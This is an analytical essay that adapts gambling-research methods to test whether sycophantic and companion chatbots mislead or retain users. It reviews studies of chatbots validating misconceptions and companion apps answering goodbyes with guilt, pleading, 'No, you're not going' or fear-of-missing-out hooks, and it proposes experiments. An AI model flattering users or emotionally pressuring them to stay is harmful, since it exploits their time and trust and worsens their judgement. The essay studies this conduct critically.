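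To detect a disguised loss, researchers have to measure the actual benefit and the perceived benefit in the same task. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) came closest to doing this. In the study, 24 students new to machine learning tried to debug two models, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. On average, they achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the highly sycophantic one.

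Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 17 of the 24 did not notice the difference in sycophancy. Some blamed their own prompts for the poor results. But when asked whether the model had improved significantly, they gave higher ratings after working with the less sycophantic chatbot. A sample of 24 could also be too small to reveal moderate differences in the other ratings.

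In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the highly sycophantic chatbot validated students' misconceptions and also gave less accurate answers to questions that contained them. Because students received more validation and worse help together, the experiment cannot show whether the validation hid the bad help or whether novices would also have missed bad help from a neutral chatbot.

### Confidence without discovery

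A chatbot can also create a false sense of progress without compliments, through the evidence it selects. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule, but not that the rule was three even numbers. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received new sequences from a chatbot.

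Someone who guesses "numbers increasing by two" learns little from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the real rule. The sequence 2-8-14 is more useful because it fits the rule but contradicts the guess. The rule was found by 5.9% of people with the default chatbot, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even numbers. Most people in both groups failed, but those who saw random numbers were much more aware of it. Their confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale, while confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot.

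Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Let *d*₀ be the first sequence, *h* any possible rule and *h*\* the rule that the person proposes. An unbiased source draws the next sequence, *d*₁, from the true rule. A sycophantic source draws it from *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*), the sequences one would expect if the person's guess were correct. If people propose rules in proportion to how strongly they believe them, and treat *d*₁ as independent evidence, then averaging over all the proposals and replies gives

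E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The group's average belief is the same as before, so the group has learned nothing. But each person keeps seeing sequences that fit *h*\* and becomes more confident in it. This happens even if they are neither vain nor irrational, as long as they don't realise the chatbot chose its examples to match their guess.

Among people who used a fifth version of the chatbot, which was told to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule. That is no worse than the 5.9% who found it with the default chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples hindered people more than the compliments did. A test of praise should therefore keep the information in the replies constant.

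### Building the chatbot test

The chatbot version of the slot machine experiment needs a task with a checkable result. Suppose participants correct a household budget spreadsheet in which the researchers have planted 20 errors, and earn 50 cents for each error they correct. People who rarely use spreadsheets are the best participants, because experts would see immediately whether the chatbot's advice was any good.

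Each session contains 20 chatbot replies. The researchers decide in advance which will be useful, just as the simulator fixed its wins and losses. Six replies are useful because they identify an uncorrected error and explain how to correct it. The other 14 are true but useless, such as a general remark about how spreadsheets add up columns. To produce useful replies at the right moments, the model needs information about which errors remain. Bo and colleagues solved a similar problem by giving the solutions to a separate model, which identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this on to the chatbot.

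The researchers then randomly assign participants to one of three versions:

- The praising chatbot adds a line such as "you're really getting somewhere" to all six useful replies and to six of the useless ones. The remaining eight useless replies have no praise.
- The plain chatbot gives the same information, with neutral text of the same length in place of the praise.
- The labelling chatbot gives the plain replies, but adds "this doesn't identify an error" to all 14 useless ones. It corresponds to the slot machine with negative sounds.

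Before the experiment, the researchers should check that people recognize the praise as praise and that it changes nothing else. They could use the questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. In one of its experiments, people rated high-sycophancy chatbots higher on the overall scale than low-sycophancy ones (*d* = 2.32, a very large difference). For the spreadsheet task, the praising chatbot should score higher than the plain one on obsequiousness but about the same on uncritical agreement. The praise should also be moderate, since people may distrust extravagant compliments.

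At the end, participants estimate how many of the 20 replies helped them to correct an error, and how many errors they corrected. They give counts, which can be right or wrong, because a question like "How helpful was the chatbot?" might instead measure how much they liked it. Participants then see each reply again and say whether it helped, as the slot players did with the 20 outcomes.

The number of replies that help a person may differ from the number planned, because people may ignore good advice or get an idea from a useless remark. The researchers should therefore use the log of corrections to count the helpful replies for each person, following a rule set in advance. For example, a reply could count as helpful if the person corrects the relevant error within the next two minutes. Raters who do not know which version the person used can decide unclear cases.

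People's overestimates need a comparison group because people may overestimate a chatbot's help even when it doesn't flatter them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked people to predict how long simple tasks would take with and without AI, and timed others doing them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds, while the actual saving was 7.5. If *b* is a group's average estimate minus its true average, the effect of praise on the mistake is

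*b*(praising) − *b*(plain).

### An example with invented numbers

The following averages are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Praising | Plain | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that helped | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Participants' estimate | 9.5 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Errors corrected | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Participants' estimate | 9.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

People with the praising chatbot overestimate the number of helpful replies by 3.5, and people with the plain chatbot by 1.0, so praise adds 2.5 to the overestimate. For errors corrected, the overestimates are 2.8 and 0.8, so praise adds 2.0. The actual work is no better with praise, so the higher estimates don't reflect greater success.

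The judgements of individual replies help to explain the extra 2.5. For example, the praise group might say that three of the six useless replies with praise helped them, while the plain group says this about only one of the same six. If the two groups agree about the other eight useless replies, the praise probably made the replies it accompanied seem helpful. If the praise group also gives more credit to those eight, it more likely has a better impression of the chatbot in general.

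These results would show that praise makes people misjudge their progress. To meet the standard for harmful manipulation, the researchers would still need evidence that the praise leaves people worse off. They could let new participants try both chatbots and then choose one for a paid round, as Graydon let players choose a game. Suppose the praising chatbot is less helpful, and people correct five errors with it but seven with the plain one. Anyone who chooses the praising chatbot would then earn a dollar less. If 60 of 100 people choose it, they may have misjudged which chatbot was more useful, or they may think a friendlier one is worth a dollar.

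The researchers can separate these explanations by showing the 60 people their actual scores and letting them choose again. If 45 switch, most of the original choices were probably based on a mistake, and the 15 who stay seem to have wanted the friendlier chatbot. Some people will switch only because they think the researchers expect it, so a comparison group should receive irrelevant information before choosing again.

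### When enjoyment is the gain

In the University of Waterloo's *What does winning sound like to you?*, Dixon advises slot players, "After playing, check your wallet." Companion chatbots have no equivalent check, because a researcher cannot compare how cheerful a lonely person reports feeling with how cheerful they actually are.

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. In it, 500 people talked briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then picked one to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they do not appear to have mistaken flattery for good advice. If they wanted to feel understood, they got what they wanted, and they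 might not change their choice if told that another chatbot gave better advice. The paper's title refers to a different possible harm, to their relationships with other people, which a rating of the conversation would not measure.

Researchers can measure some emotional benefits separately from people's opinion of the chatbot. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial in which one group talked to a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup, while a control group only completed the surveys. The chatbot reduced distress, and 61.7% of its users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the control group. A researcher could test whether distress fell most among the people who reported an insight. If a more flattering version produced more reported insights but no greater fall in distress, that would resemble a loss disguised as a win, though distress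 scores are also self-reported.

Whether a study finds a gain or a loss can depend on which outcome it measures. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them. One user described people who drifted away from their friends because the chatbot kept approving of it. Another wrote that validation from an AI had improved a woman's mental health and life. A study that measured only mood might count both as gains, while one that measured only time with friends might miss the improvement in the woman's mental health. Researchers can choose an outcome less arbitrarily by asking users beforehand what they hope to get from the chatbot. If a person hopes to sleep better or argue less with a partner, researchers can measure that and compare it with the person's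 own judgement of whether the chatbot helped. If a person only wants an enjoyable conversation, researchers have no independent result to compare with that judgement.

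## Testing whether people go on when the rewards stop

Researchers may be unable to tell whether an enjoyable conversation is good for someone, but they can run an extinction test, which removes what made the conversation enjoyable and measures how long the person keeps talking. The test is particularly useful for chatbots because people may keep talking to one simply because they enjoy it. That explanation is much weaker if they continue once every reply is dull.

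### Rare rewards and long persistence

Gambling researchers took the idea from B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour. Knapp (1997), in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*, traces Skinner's first remarks on gambling to his 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior*. Skinner argued there that rewards given after a varying number of responses produce more behaviour than rewards given after a fixed number, and that the behaviour lasts longer once the rewards end. On this account, a player's long-run loss has little effect on whether they keep playing, because immediate consequences control what people do.

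Skinner saw the same kind of reward schedule behind hunting, art and scientific research, including his own long hours in the laboratory. He objected to gambling because winning doesn't depend on doing anything useful. So a chatbot isn't manipulative just because its best replies come unpredictably, since most friends' best replies do too.

James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, tested how the frequency of wins affects persistence. They had 122 people play a simulated slot machine that paid out on either 30% or 70% of gambles. On each trial, participants chose between staking 3p and skipping. Once they had won £10, the machine paid nothing for the last 50 trials. The 30% group gambled far more in those trials than the 70% group. The paper's regression coefficients imply about 19 to 26 gambles for the 30% group, depending on the pause between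 trials, and 6 to 8 for the 70% group.

Some of that gap may come from practice. With an average win worth 20p, people in the 30% groups gained about 3.9p per gamble and needed roughly 250 gambles to reach £10, while the 70% groups needed about 75. Eighteen people dropped out and were replaced. Most of them came from the group with rare wins and long pauses, so that group may have ended up with unusually patient players.

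A more basic difficulty is that persistence can be reasonable. As *Affective–associative two-process theory* explains, people whose rewards were uncertain need more unrewarded responses to discover that something has changed. If each response wins with probability *p*, the chance of *n* losses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 70%, three losses in a row happen less than 3% of the time, but when *p* is 30%, it takes nine to bring the chance below 5%. Participants in the 30% groups gambled well past that point on average, but checking whether the rewards had stopped cost them only 3p a try.

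James and colleagues compared rare rewards with frequent ones, but both came at random, so they did not test the effect of unpredictability itself. The studies they review on that effect have mixed results. One found no difference between random-ratio and variable-ratio schedules in gambling, and an animal study found none among fixed, variable and random schedules. More recent work found greater persistence on random schedules than on fixed ones, particularly when rewards were very rare. The evidence behind Idaho's ban on unpredictable rewards for minors is therefore less settled than popular accounts of gambling suggest.

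### Do near misses keep people playing?

Skinner also proposed in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes a person more likely to play on, at no cost to the machine's owner. He reasoned that two cherries regularly appear as part of a win, so seeing them becomes rewarding in itself.

The most cited test is by Kassinove and Schare (2001), which Pisklak and colleagues review in detail. Participants played 50 trials on a simulated four-reel machine for money, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of trials. Wins and near misses then stopped, and the three groups went on for an average of 5.88, 10.26 and 6.66 more plays, respectively. Kassinove and Schare suggested that near misses at 15% came too rarely to become linked with winning, and at 45% came too often without a win.

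These averages are not very reliable. The standard deviation in the 30% group was 11.47, larger than the average itself. Nobody can play fewer than zero times, so a few people who played for very long probably pulled the average up. Pisklak and colleagues also find it puzzling that the groups differed, because no group saw near misses during the extinction phase. Some later papers, including *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, still treat the 30% figure as established.

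In *Near wins prolong gambling on a video lottery terminal* (Côté et al., 2003), near misses continued after the wins stopped. Players who saw near misses on 27% of these losing trials played 33% more games than players who saw none. But in the first phase, which had 48 trials, 12 near misses and 9 wins, a near miss came just before every win, so the chance of winning the next game was 75% after a near miss, compared with about 19% overall. This gave players a good reason to continue after a near miss, which they never have on a real machine. For the control group, near misses and wins stopped at the same time, which may have made the change easier to notice.

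Other studies also found little evidence that near misses keep people playing. Pisklak and colleagues report that Ghezzi and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments and found an effect of near-miss frequency in only one, where a rate of 66% was most effective. MacLin and colleagues (2007) found that people persisted most when the near-miss rate was 45%, but the difference was not significant. Records from 36 players at casino roulette terminals showed no sign that near misses prolonged play.

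### Pigeons, students and a test of the test

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments, beginning with pigeons because researchers can control a pigeon's hunger and history. A bird pecked a white circle, and three other circles lit up from left to right. Three reds meant food. In a near miss the first two were red, and in a far miss the last two were. For 15 long sessions, a fifth of pecks won. Then the food stopped, and either near misses or far misses replaced the wins. Each bird went through both versions.

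Eight pigeons pecked an average of 613 times with near misses and 784 times with far misses. When the researchers coloured the losing circles blue instead of leaving them dark, the order reversed, with 678 pecks for near misses and 573 for far misses. Neither difference was significant.

The human version used 296 students. They started with 50 cents, paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on a fifth of plays, so they gained 3 cents per play on average. The extinction phase began after 300 plays, when the wins stopped but each play still cost 5 cents. Nobody told the students about the change, and they could leave with their money at any time. Only 178 students reached this phase. Many of them played more than 100 further times, losing over $5 of their earnings, but those who saw near misses did not persist reliably longer than those who saw far misses (*p* = .148).

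Losing 118 students does not bias this comparison, because both groups had the same experience until the wins stopped. But the result is only mild evidence that near misses have no effect. The data are about 2.4 times as likely if near misses have no effect as if they have one (a Bayes factor of about 2.4).

A third experiment checked whether an extinction test can detect this kind of reward. Eight new pigeons learned that one coloured circle always came before food and another never did. They pecked almost only at the food signal, although pecking it had no effect, so they had clearly learned what it meant. The food then stopped, and the birds saw the food signal after 80% of their responses in one condition and after 20% in the other. They persisted about equally in both. With eight birds, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 160 pecks in either direction.

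If a genuine signal of food does not prolong responding after rewards stop, the test may be unable to show whether near misses do. This weakens both the original findings and the failed replications. The problem is less serious for studies of how often rewards come, since James and colleagues found a large difference with a similar test. Chatbot researchers could therefore use extinction to compare reward schedules, but if removing the rewards reveals no effect of a heart symbol or a typing indicator, they should not conclude that it is harmless.

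### Wanting to continue and continuing

A systematic review, *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017), seems to contradict Pisklak and colleagues. It examined 51 studies and concluded that near misses motivate continued play. Nine studies supported the effect on motivation, many of them by asking players how much they wanted to go on. Only three found longer sessions, including Kassinove and Schare's and Côté's. Three others found no effect on the number of gambles.

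Later replications follow the same pattern. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) ran preregistered experiments, with predictions fixed in advance, on about 150 to 170 people each. After near misses, people reported more desire to continue, started the next spin sooner and bet more than after other losses. The experiments did not measure how long people played. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* summarises a preregistered scratch-card replication by Stange and Dixon (2020) that did measure further gambling. Near misses raised the urge to gamble, but people did not buy more cards after them.

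Near misses probably make people want to continue, but there is no reliable evidence that they make sessions longer. They could still cost players money, because faster play and larger bets raise the loss per hour. Most of the persistence studies also left out problem gamblers. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak asks other researchers to test this group. A chatbot study should therefore count messages as well as ask users whether they feel like going on.

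### A slot machine with intentions

Riva, Sacchi and Brambilla (2015) prolonged play by changing only how they described the machine. They asked students to try an online slot machine, supposedly for market research (Fradera, 2015, *Slot machines are more addictive*). The students had to spin once and could then continue as long as they liked. Some first read that the machine decides who wins "any time she wants", and that "she may choose to make fun of you" with a run of losses. The others read that "a mathematical algorithm" controlled it (Ronson, *Human-like Slot Machines Cost Gamblers More Money*).

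Students who read a description of the machine as having intentions played significantly longer, often by a third or more, though individuals varied widely. They also played longer in further studies where unspent points could be exchanged for sweets or cash. Riva and colleagues suggest that feeling socially connected to the machine makes playing more exciting. However, the description did not increase excitement in their last and largest study, so the explanation remains uncertain.

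The two descriptions differ in more than how humanlike they are. The algorithm in the control text delivers "a certain overall number of wins and losses", which may remind readers of the odds. The other text gives them a reason to keep playing through a losing streak, because "she" might change her mind. Similarly, when a chatbot turns cold, users may take a run of flat replies for a bad mood and wait for it to pass.

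### Building the chatbot test

No published experiment seems to have put a chatbot's rewards on different schedules. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of a chatbot for four weeks, but varied the use of voice and the type of conversation rather than the reward schedule. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) borrows the pattern of rare, unpredictable events from research on reinforcement, but measures reactions to such an event, not what anyone does to obtain a reward. The following design is therefore untried.

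Participants talk to a companion chatbot about their lives. Only messages that reveal something personal can earn a reward, and software identifies these as they arrive. The reward is a warm reply in which the chatbot's character reveals something in return. All other replies are flat, meaning polite, brief and relevant, with no questions. The researchers need to limit rewards to one kind of message because everyone has to write something to get any reply. If every message could earn a warm reply, a yoked control would receive warm replies on the same terms as their partner.

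On a random-ratio schedule with reward probability *p*, the number of disclosures needed for the next warm reply, *N*, follows

P(*N* = *n*) = (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) × *p*, with an average of 1/*p*.

On a random-ratio schedule with *p* = 0.25, a warm reply takes four disclosures on average. A variable-ratio schedule also averages four if the required number is equally likely to be anything from one to seven. But after six flat replies in a row, the next reply is certain to be warm on the variable-ratio schedule, while on the random-ratio schedule the chance is still 25%.

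Software should draw each reward independently. Pisklak and colleagues put three wins in every block of 15 plays, so a student could never see more than 24 losses in a row before the extinction phase. Independent draws remove this limit, but some people will get more warm replies than others. Over 40 disclosures, the number of warm replies averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.7.

The researchers randomly assign participants to five groups:

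- The random group receives warm replies to disclosures with a probability of 25%.
- The constant group receives one after every disclosure.
- Each person in the yoked group receives warm replies at the same points as a partner in the random group.
- The regular group receives one after every fourth disclosure.
- The unchanged group starts on the same schedule as the random group and stays on it to the end.

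Everyone first exchanges 40 messages with the chatbot. Participants then see a notice that they have earned their full payment and can close the chat whenever they like. The rewards continue for five more messages so that they don't stop just as the notice appears. After that, every reply is flat, except in the unchanged group. *Cognitive distortions and gambling near-misses in Internet Gaming Disorder* used a similar structure on a slot machine task, with 30 compulsory trials followed by up to 30 more that participants could quit at any point.

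Researchers should keep everyone who leaves during the five extra messages in the analysis, with a count of zero flat replies. The schedules differ from the first message, so bored people might leave one group early and, if they were excluded, make the rest of that group look more persistent than it is. Pisklak and colleagues could safely leave out early quitters because those people left before the groups were treated differently. The delay before each reply should also be the same for everyone, because in the slot machine study by James and colleagues, players used to rare wins persisted longer if they had waited ten seconds between trials instead of three.

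### Reading the curve

The main result is a curve showing the share of each group still chatting after *t* further replies. The numbers below are invented.

| Further replies | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 80% | 58% | 30% | 10% |
| Constant | 100% | 55% | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Yoked | 100% | 78% | 55% | 28% | 9% |
| Regular | 100% | 71% | 46% | 21% | 7% |
| Unchanged | 100% | 91% | 80% | 61% | 36% |

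Half the random group has left after about 13 flat replies, and half the constant group after about 6. Medians are safer than averages here because a few people who stay very long can distort an average. If nine people leave after 4 replies and one stays for 104, the average is 14, although nobody left near that point. A curve also works when sessions have an upper limit, because people who reach the limit count as still chatting.

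In this example, the random and yoked groups barely differ, so it mattered little whether people had earned the warmth by disclosing something. The random group continues longer than the regular group, probably because its warm replies were unpredictable, since both groups received warmth at the same rate. The gap between the random and constant groups is harder to interpret because the constant group received about four times as much warmth. An additional group could receive warm replies to its first 10 disclosures and only flat replies after that, which would match the random group's amount of warmth but in a much shorter conversation. No design can match both the amount of warmth and the length of the conversation, because rarer rewards take more messages to accumulate.

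### Reasons to stay that have nothing to do with reward

People in the constant group will notice within a few messages when the warmth stops, but people in the random group have had long flat stretches before. At *p* = 0.25, ten flat replies in a row occur by chance about 6% of the time. The curves might therefore show only how quickly each group noticed the change. To check, researchers can tell half of each group, when the warmth stops, that the chatbot will give only short replies for the rest of the session. If the informed people in the random group then leave as quickly as those in the constant group, the random group's extra persistence came from uncertainty about whether the warmth would return. If they still stay longer, the schedule has had an effect that knowing about the change does not remove, perhaps a habit.

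When the chatbot suddenly turns cold, some people will try to repair the conversation, which rarely happens with slot machines. They may well write "did I upset you?" and then apologise, and each attempt adds to the count of messages sent after the rewards stop. The group that was rewarded every time has seen the sharpest change and may make the most attempts, which would hide an effect of random rewards. Raters who don't know which group each person was in can mark these messages, and the researchers can report the curves with and without the people who sent them. The attempts are also worth studying in their own right, because a user trying to win back a chatbot's affection is under a kind of pressure that slot machines don't exert.

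People can also keep chatting out of politeness, so the flat replies contain no questions and the chat closes with a button instead of a farewell. How people respond when a chatbot answers their goodbye needs a separate test. Researchers could adapt Riva's method to test how much it matters that the chatbot seems like a person, telling half the participants that "Mia decides how much she wants to share with you" and the other half that a program chooses between two styles of reply. Both descriptions should give equally little information about how often warm replies come, to avoid the flaw in the original comparison. If only the people who read about Mia persist, the schedule's effect probably depends on their seeing the chatbot as someone with moods.

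Other participants may stay because they have nothing better to do. Pisklak and colleagues had the opposite problem, and suspected that many of their students left early because the money was too small. In the chatbot study, participants could receive a $3 bonus that shrinks by 5 cents with every message they send after the notice, with the balance always on the screen. Someone who sends 20 more messages to a chatbot that gives only flat replies would lose a dollar. The next day, the researchers can ask participants whether those messages were worth the money, and compare their answers with those of the unchanged group, who also lost 5 cents per message but whose chatbot was still sometimes warm.

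## Testing whether a chatbot keeps people after they say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues changed only how the chatbot answered a goodbye, whereas an extinction test removes the rewards. Their experiment is the closest existing counterpart to the gambling studies of persistence. Participants chatted for a fixed time and could then stop without penalty, and the researchers measured how long they stayed. Unlike slot machine players, the participants had also just said they were leaving.

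### How six apps answer a goodbye

The researchers first audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers saved the companion's reply and repeated the procedure 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats could not affect the result. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies by hand and agreed on nearly all of them.

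They found six tactics. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages and cover the 1,000 farewells on the five apps other than Flourish.

| Tactic | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 58 |
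| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as before | 12 |

The counts add up to 401, but only 374 replies were manipulative, so some must have combined tactics. Those 374 replies put the overall rate on the five apps at 37.4%. The abstract of the paper's first version gave 43%. The current abstract gives 37%, although the closing discussion still uses the phrase "nearly half".

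The rate of manipulative replies varied widely between apps: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted this, and they take it as evidence that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. But one app is weak evidence, and the other five apps' rates are not clearly related to their sources of income. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the two highest rates, carried advertising at the time, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five.

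The audit also cannot show that anyone designed these replies to keep users, and the researchers leave that question open. The replies could come from a company's instructions, from the model's training, or from the character itself, since users write many of the characters on these apps.

Some of the replies are also mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say at the door. The coders judged the wording of a reply, not its effect on a person's reasoning. Without the premature-exit category, the rate would fall to about 25%, or slightly more if some replies in that category also used another tactic.

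### The farewell experiment

To find out whether such replies work, the researchers recruited US adults online in May 2025 and analysed data from 1,161 of them. Each earned $3 for talking to a companion chatbot called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. After 15 minutes, participants saw a message that the required time was over and that they would now say goodbye. They chose one of three farewells to send, such as "I'm going to head off now". Their instructions were to wait for Jessie's reply, after which they could leave or keep chatting for as long as they wanted.

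The software then gave each person one of six scripted replies at random. The control group read, "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." The other five groups read replies based on the audit, one for each tactic except ignoring the goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The emotional-neglect reply was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

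A prominent "End Conversation" button appeared after the reply, and anyone who clicked it had to confirm once. Participants could stay for up to ten more minutes and received 17 cents for each extra minute. The researchers did not tell them about this payment beforehand, so it gave them no reason to stay.

| Average after the farewell | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
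| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

The other three groups stayed an average of 43 to 63 seconds. All five tactics led people to stay significantly longer and write significantly more messages and words than the control reply did.

### What "up to 14 times" means

According to the abstract, manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times. This figure comes from the number of messages in the fear-of-missing-out group, which averaged 3.60, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The difference of 3.37 messages is about 14.7 times the control average. By the same calculation, the gain was about five times the control average for time and six times for words.

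The ratio is large mainly because the control group sent almost no messages. If they had each sent one message, the same gain of 3.37 messages would have been an increase of 3.4 times. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds after a 15-minute chat. The emotional-neglect reply added 26 seconds and less than one message.

Even these gains are hard to attribute entirely to manipulation, because the control reply completes the goodbye while the others invite an answer. A participant who types "Sure what is it?" has to wait for a response before leaving. One who types "I'm leaving now" is resisting the chatbot, but still adds a message and three words to the measure of engagement. The experiment didn't test a harmless reply that invites an answer, such as "Goodbye! Did you enjoy our chat?", which might also have produced more messages than the control.

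The averages also don't show how much people varied. In the fear-of-missing-out group, the standard deviation was 109 seconds, larger than the average of 98. Some people must have stayed for several minutes while many left quickly, so a curve like the one for the extinction test would be more informative.

Combining the experiment with the audit gives a rough idea of the effect on total use. Suppose each tactic adds as many seconds in a real app as it did in the laboratory. Weighting those gains by how often the five apps used each tactic gives about 16 extra seconds per farewell:

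(128 × 27 + 79 × 26 + 74 × 39 + 58 × 82 + 50 × 47) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 15.5

Only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in the researchers' data sets contained a farewell, so the average gain would be about two to four seconds per conversation. The gain could be much larger among people who are attached to a companion, or when an app sends repeated pleas to stay. But manipulative goodbyes like those in the experiment explain almost none of the two hours a day that Character.AI's users reportedly spend on the app.

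### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Staying an extra minute would be unobjectionable if people had simply enjoyed it, so after the chat participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer or wrote more.

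Curiosity helped to explain the extra time, messages and words in the fear-of-missing-out group. In the emotional-neglect group, it worked in the opposite direction, perhaps because the chatbot's neediness put people off. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words in every manipulative condition, but not the extra time. This pattern fits people protesting in short bursts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the gains.

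The enjoyment result is the most relevant to manipulation, and a second experiment supports it. People who received the fear-of-missing-out reply after 15 minutes of chat rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at 56.8 out of 100, compared with 57.7 in the control group. Their curiosity was clearly higher, at 67.7 compared with 52.5.

Curiosity seems to explain only a small part of the gain. In the second experiment, the effect through curiosity was about six or seven seconds and 0.25 to 0.30 messages, less than a tenth of the total gain if that was similar to the gain in the main experiment. Much of the rest may come from the habit of answering someone who has just spoken. The ratings are also limited because participants gave them after the conversation, when they already knew what Jessie's "one more thing" was, and because the feelings were not randomly assigned.

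The messages people sent after the reply are more informative. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, 50 from each manipulative condition. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. This percentage excludes participants who sent nothing after the reply.

Participants replied politely in 42.8% of the conversations, and in more than half of those that followed the premature-exit and emotional-neglect replies. When Jessie pleaded, one person answered, "You have been more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had supposedly grabbed by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Only 14.8% reacted negatively. In the fear-of-missing-out condition, participants expressed curiosity in every coded conversation.

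This experiment may have been unlikely to produce guilt. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on a close relationship, and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and had no reason to expect to meet it again. The absence of guilt here is therefore weak evidence about how someone who has confided in the same companion for a year would feel.

### Does a longer conversation make leaving harder?

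The second experiment tested part of this question with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 US adults. Half talked to the companion for five minutes and half for 15. Each then received either the control reply or the fear-of-missing-out reply.

The fear-of-missing-out reply again increased time, messages and words, but the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas cites the effect after five minutes as evidence that nobody should feel immune. The effect does show that the tactic can work without a bond between user and companion. The tactic may therefore have little to do with companionship, since a shopping assistant or a website's pop-up could also promise one more thing. But ten more minutes of talk does little to build a relationship, so the finding may not hold for replies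 that use guilt or for long-term users.

### Costs to the company

Keeping users in a chat for another minute may make them more likely to quit the app later. To examine this, the researchers showed 1,137 people a single exchange from an imaginary app, in which a user said goodbye and received one of the six replies. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

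The control reply, now a curt "Okay. That's all for now", scored 45.6, compared with 73.8 for restraint and 70.0 for emotional neglect. Restraint and emotional neglect also made readers more inclined to criticise the app to others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The fear-of-missing-out reply scored 43.0 and did not differ significantly from the control on any of these outcomes. The reply that kept people longest in the main experiment therefore did not appear to harm the company, though it may have looked better because the new control was so cold.

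In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. That goes somewhat beyond the data, since readers rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than the control, though they seem not to have held it against the company. In an April 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas and colleagues write that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting when they perceive manipulative intent. If so, a warning about the tactic might protect users, much as a short animation corrected slot players' mistakes about disguised losses.

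Lawmakers may also be focusing on the less effective tactics. Karpas reports that most US chatbot bills require disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, but every participant in these experiments already knew that. Oregon's rule on simulated distress and guilt fits the emotional-neglect reply better than "one more thing", though the emotional-neglect reply added 26 seconds and "one more thing" added 82 seconds.

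### Departures outside the laboratory

No independent team appears to have repeated the farewell experiment. The second experiment replicated the fear-of-missing-out result, but the same researchers ran it on the same recruitment platform. By then a participant in the first experiment had posted Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", so some later participants may have recognised the tactic.

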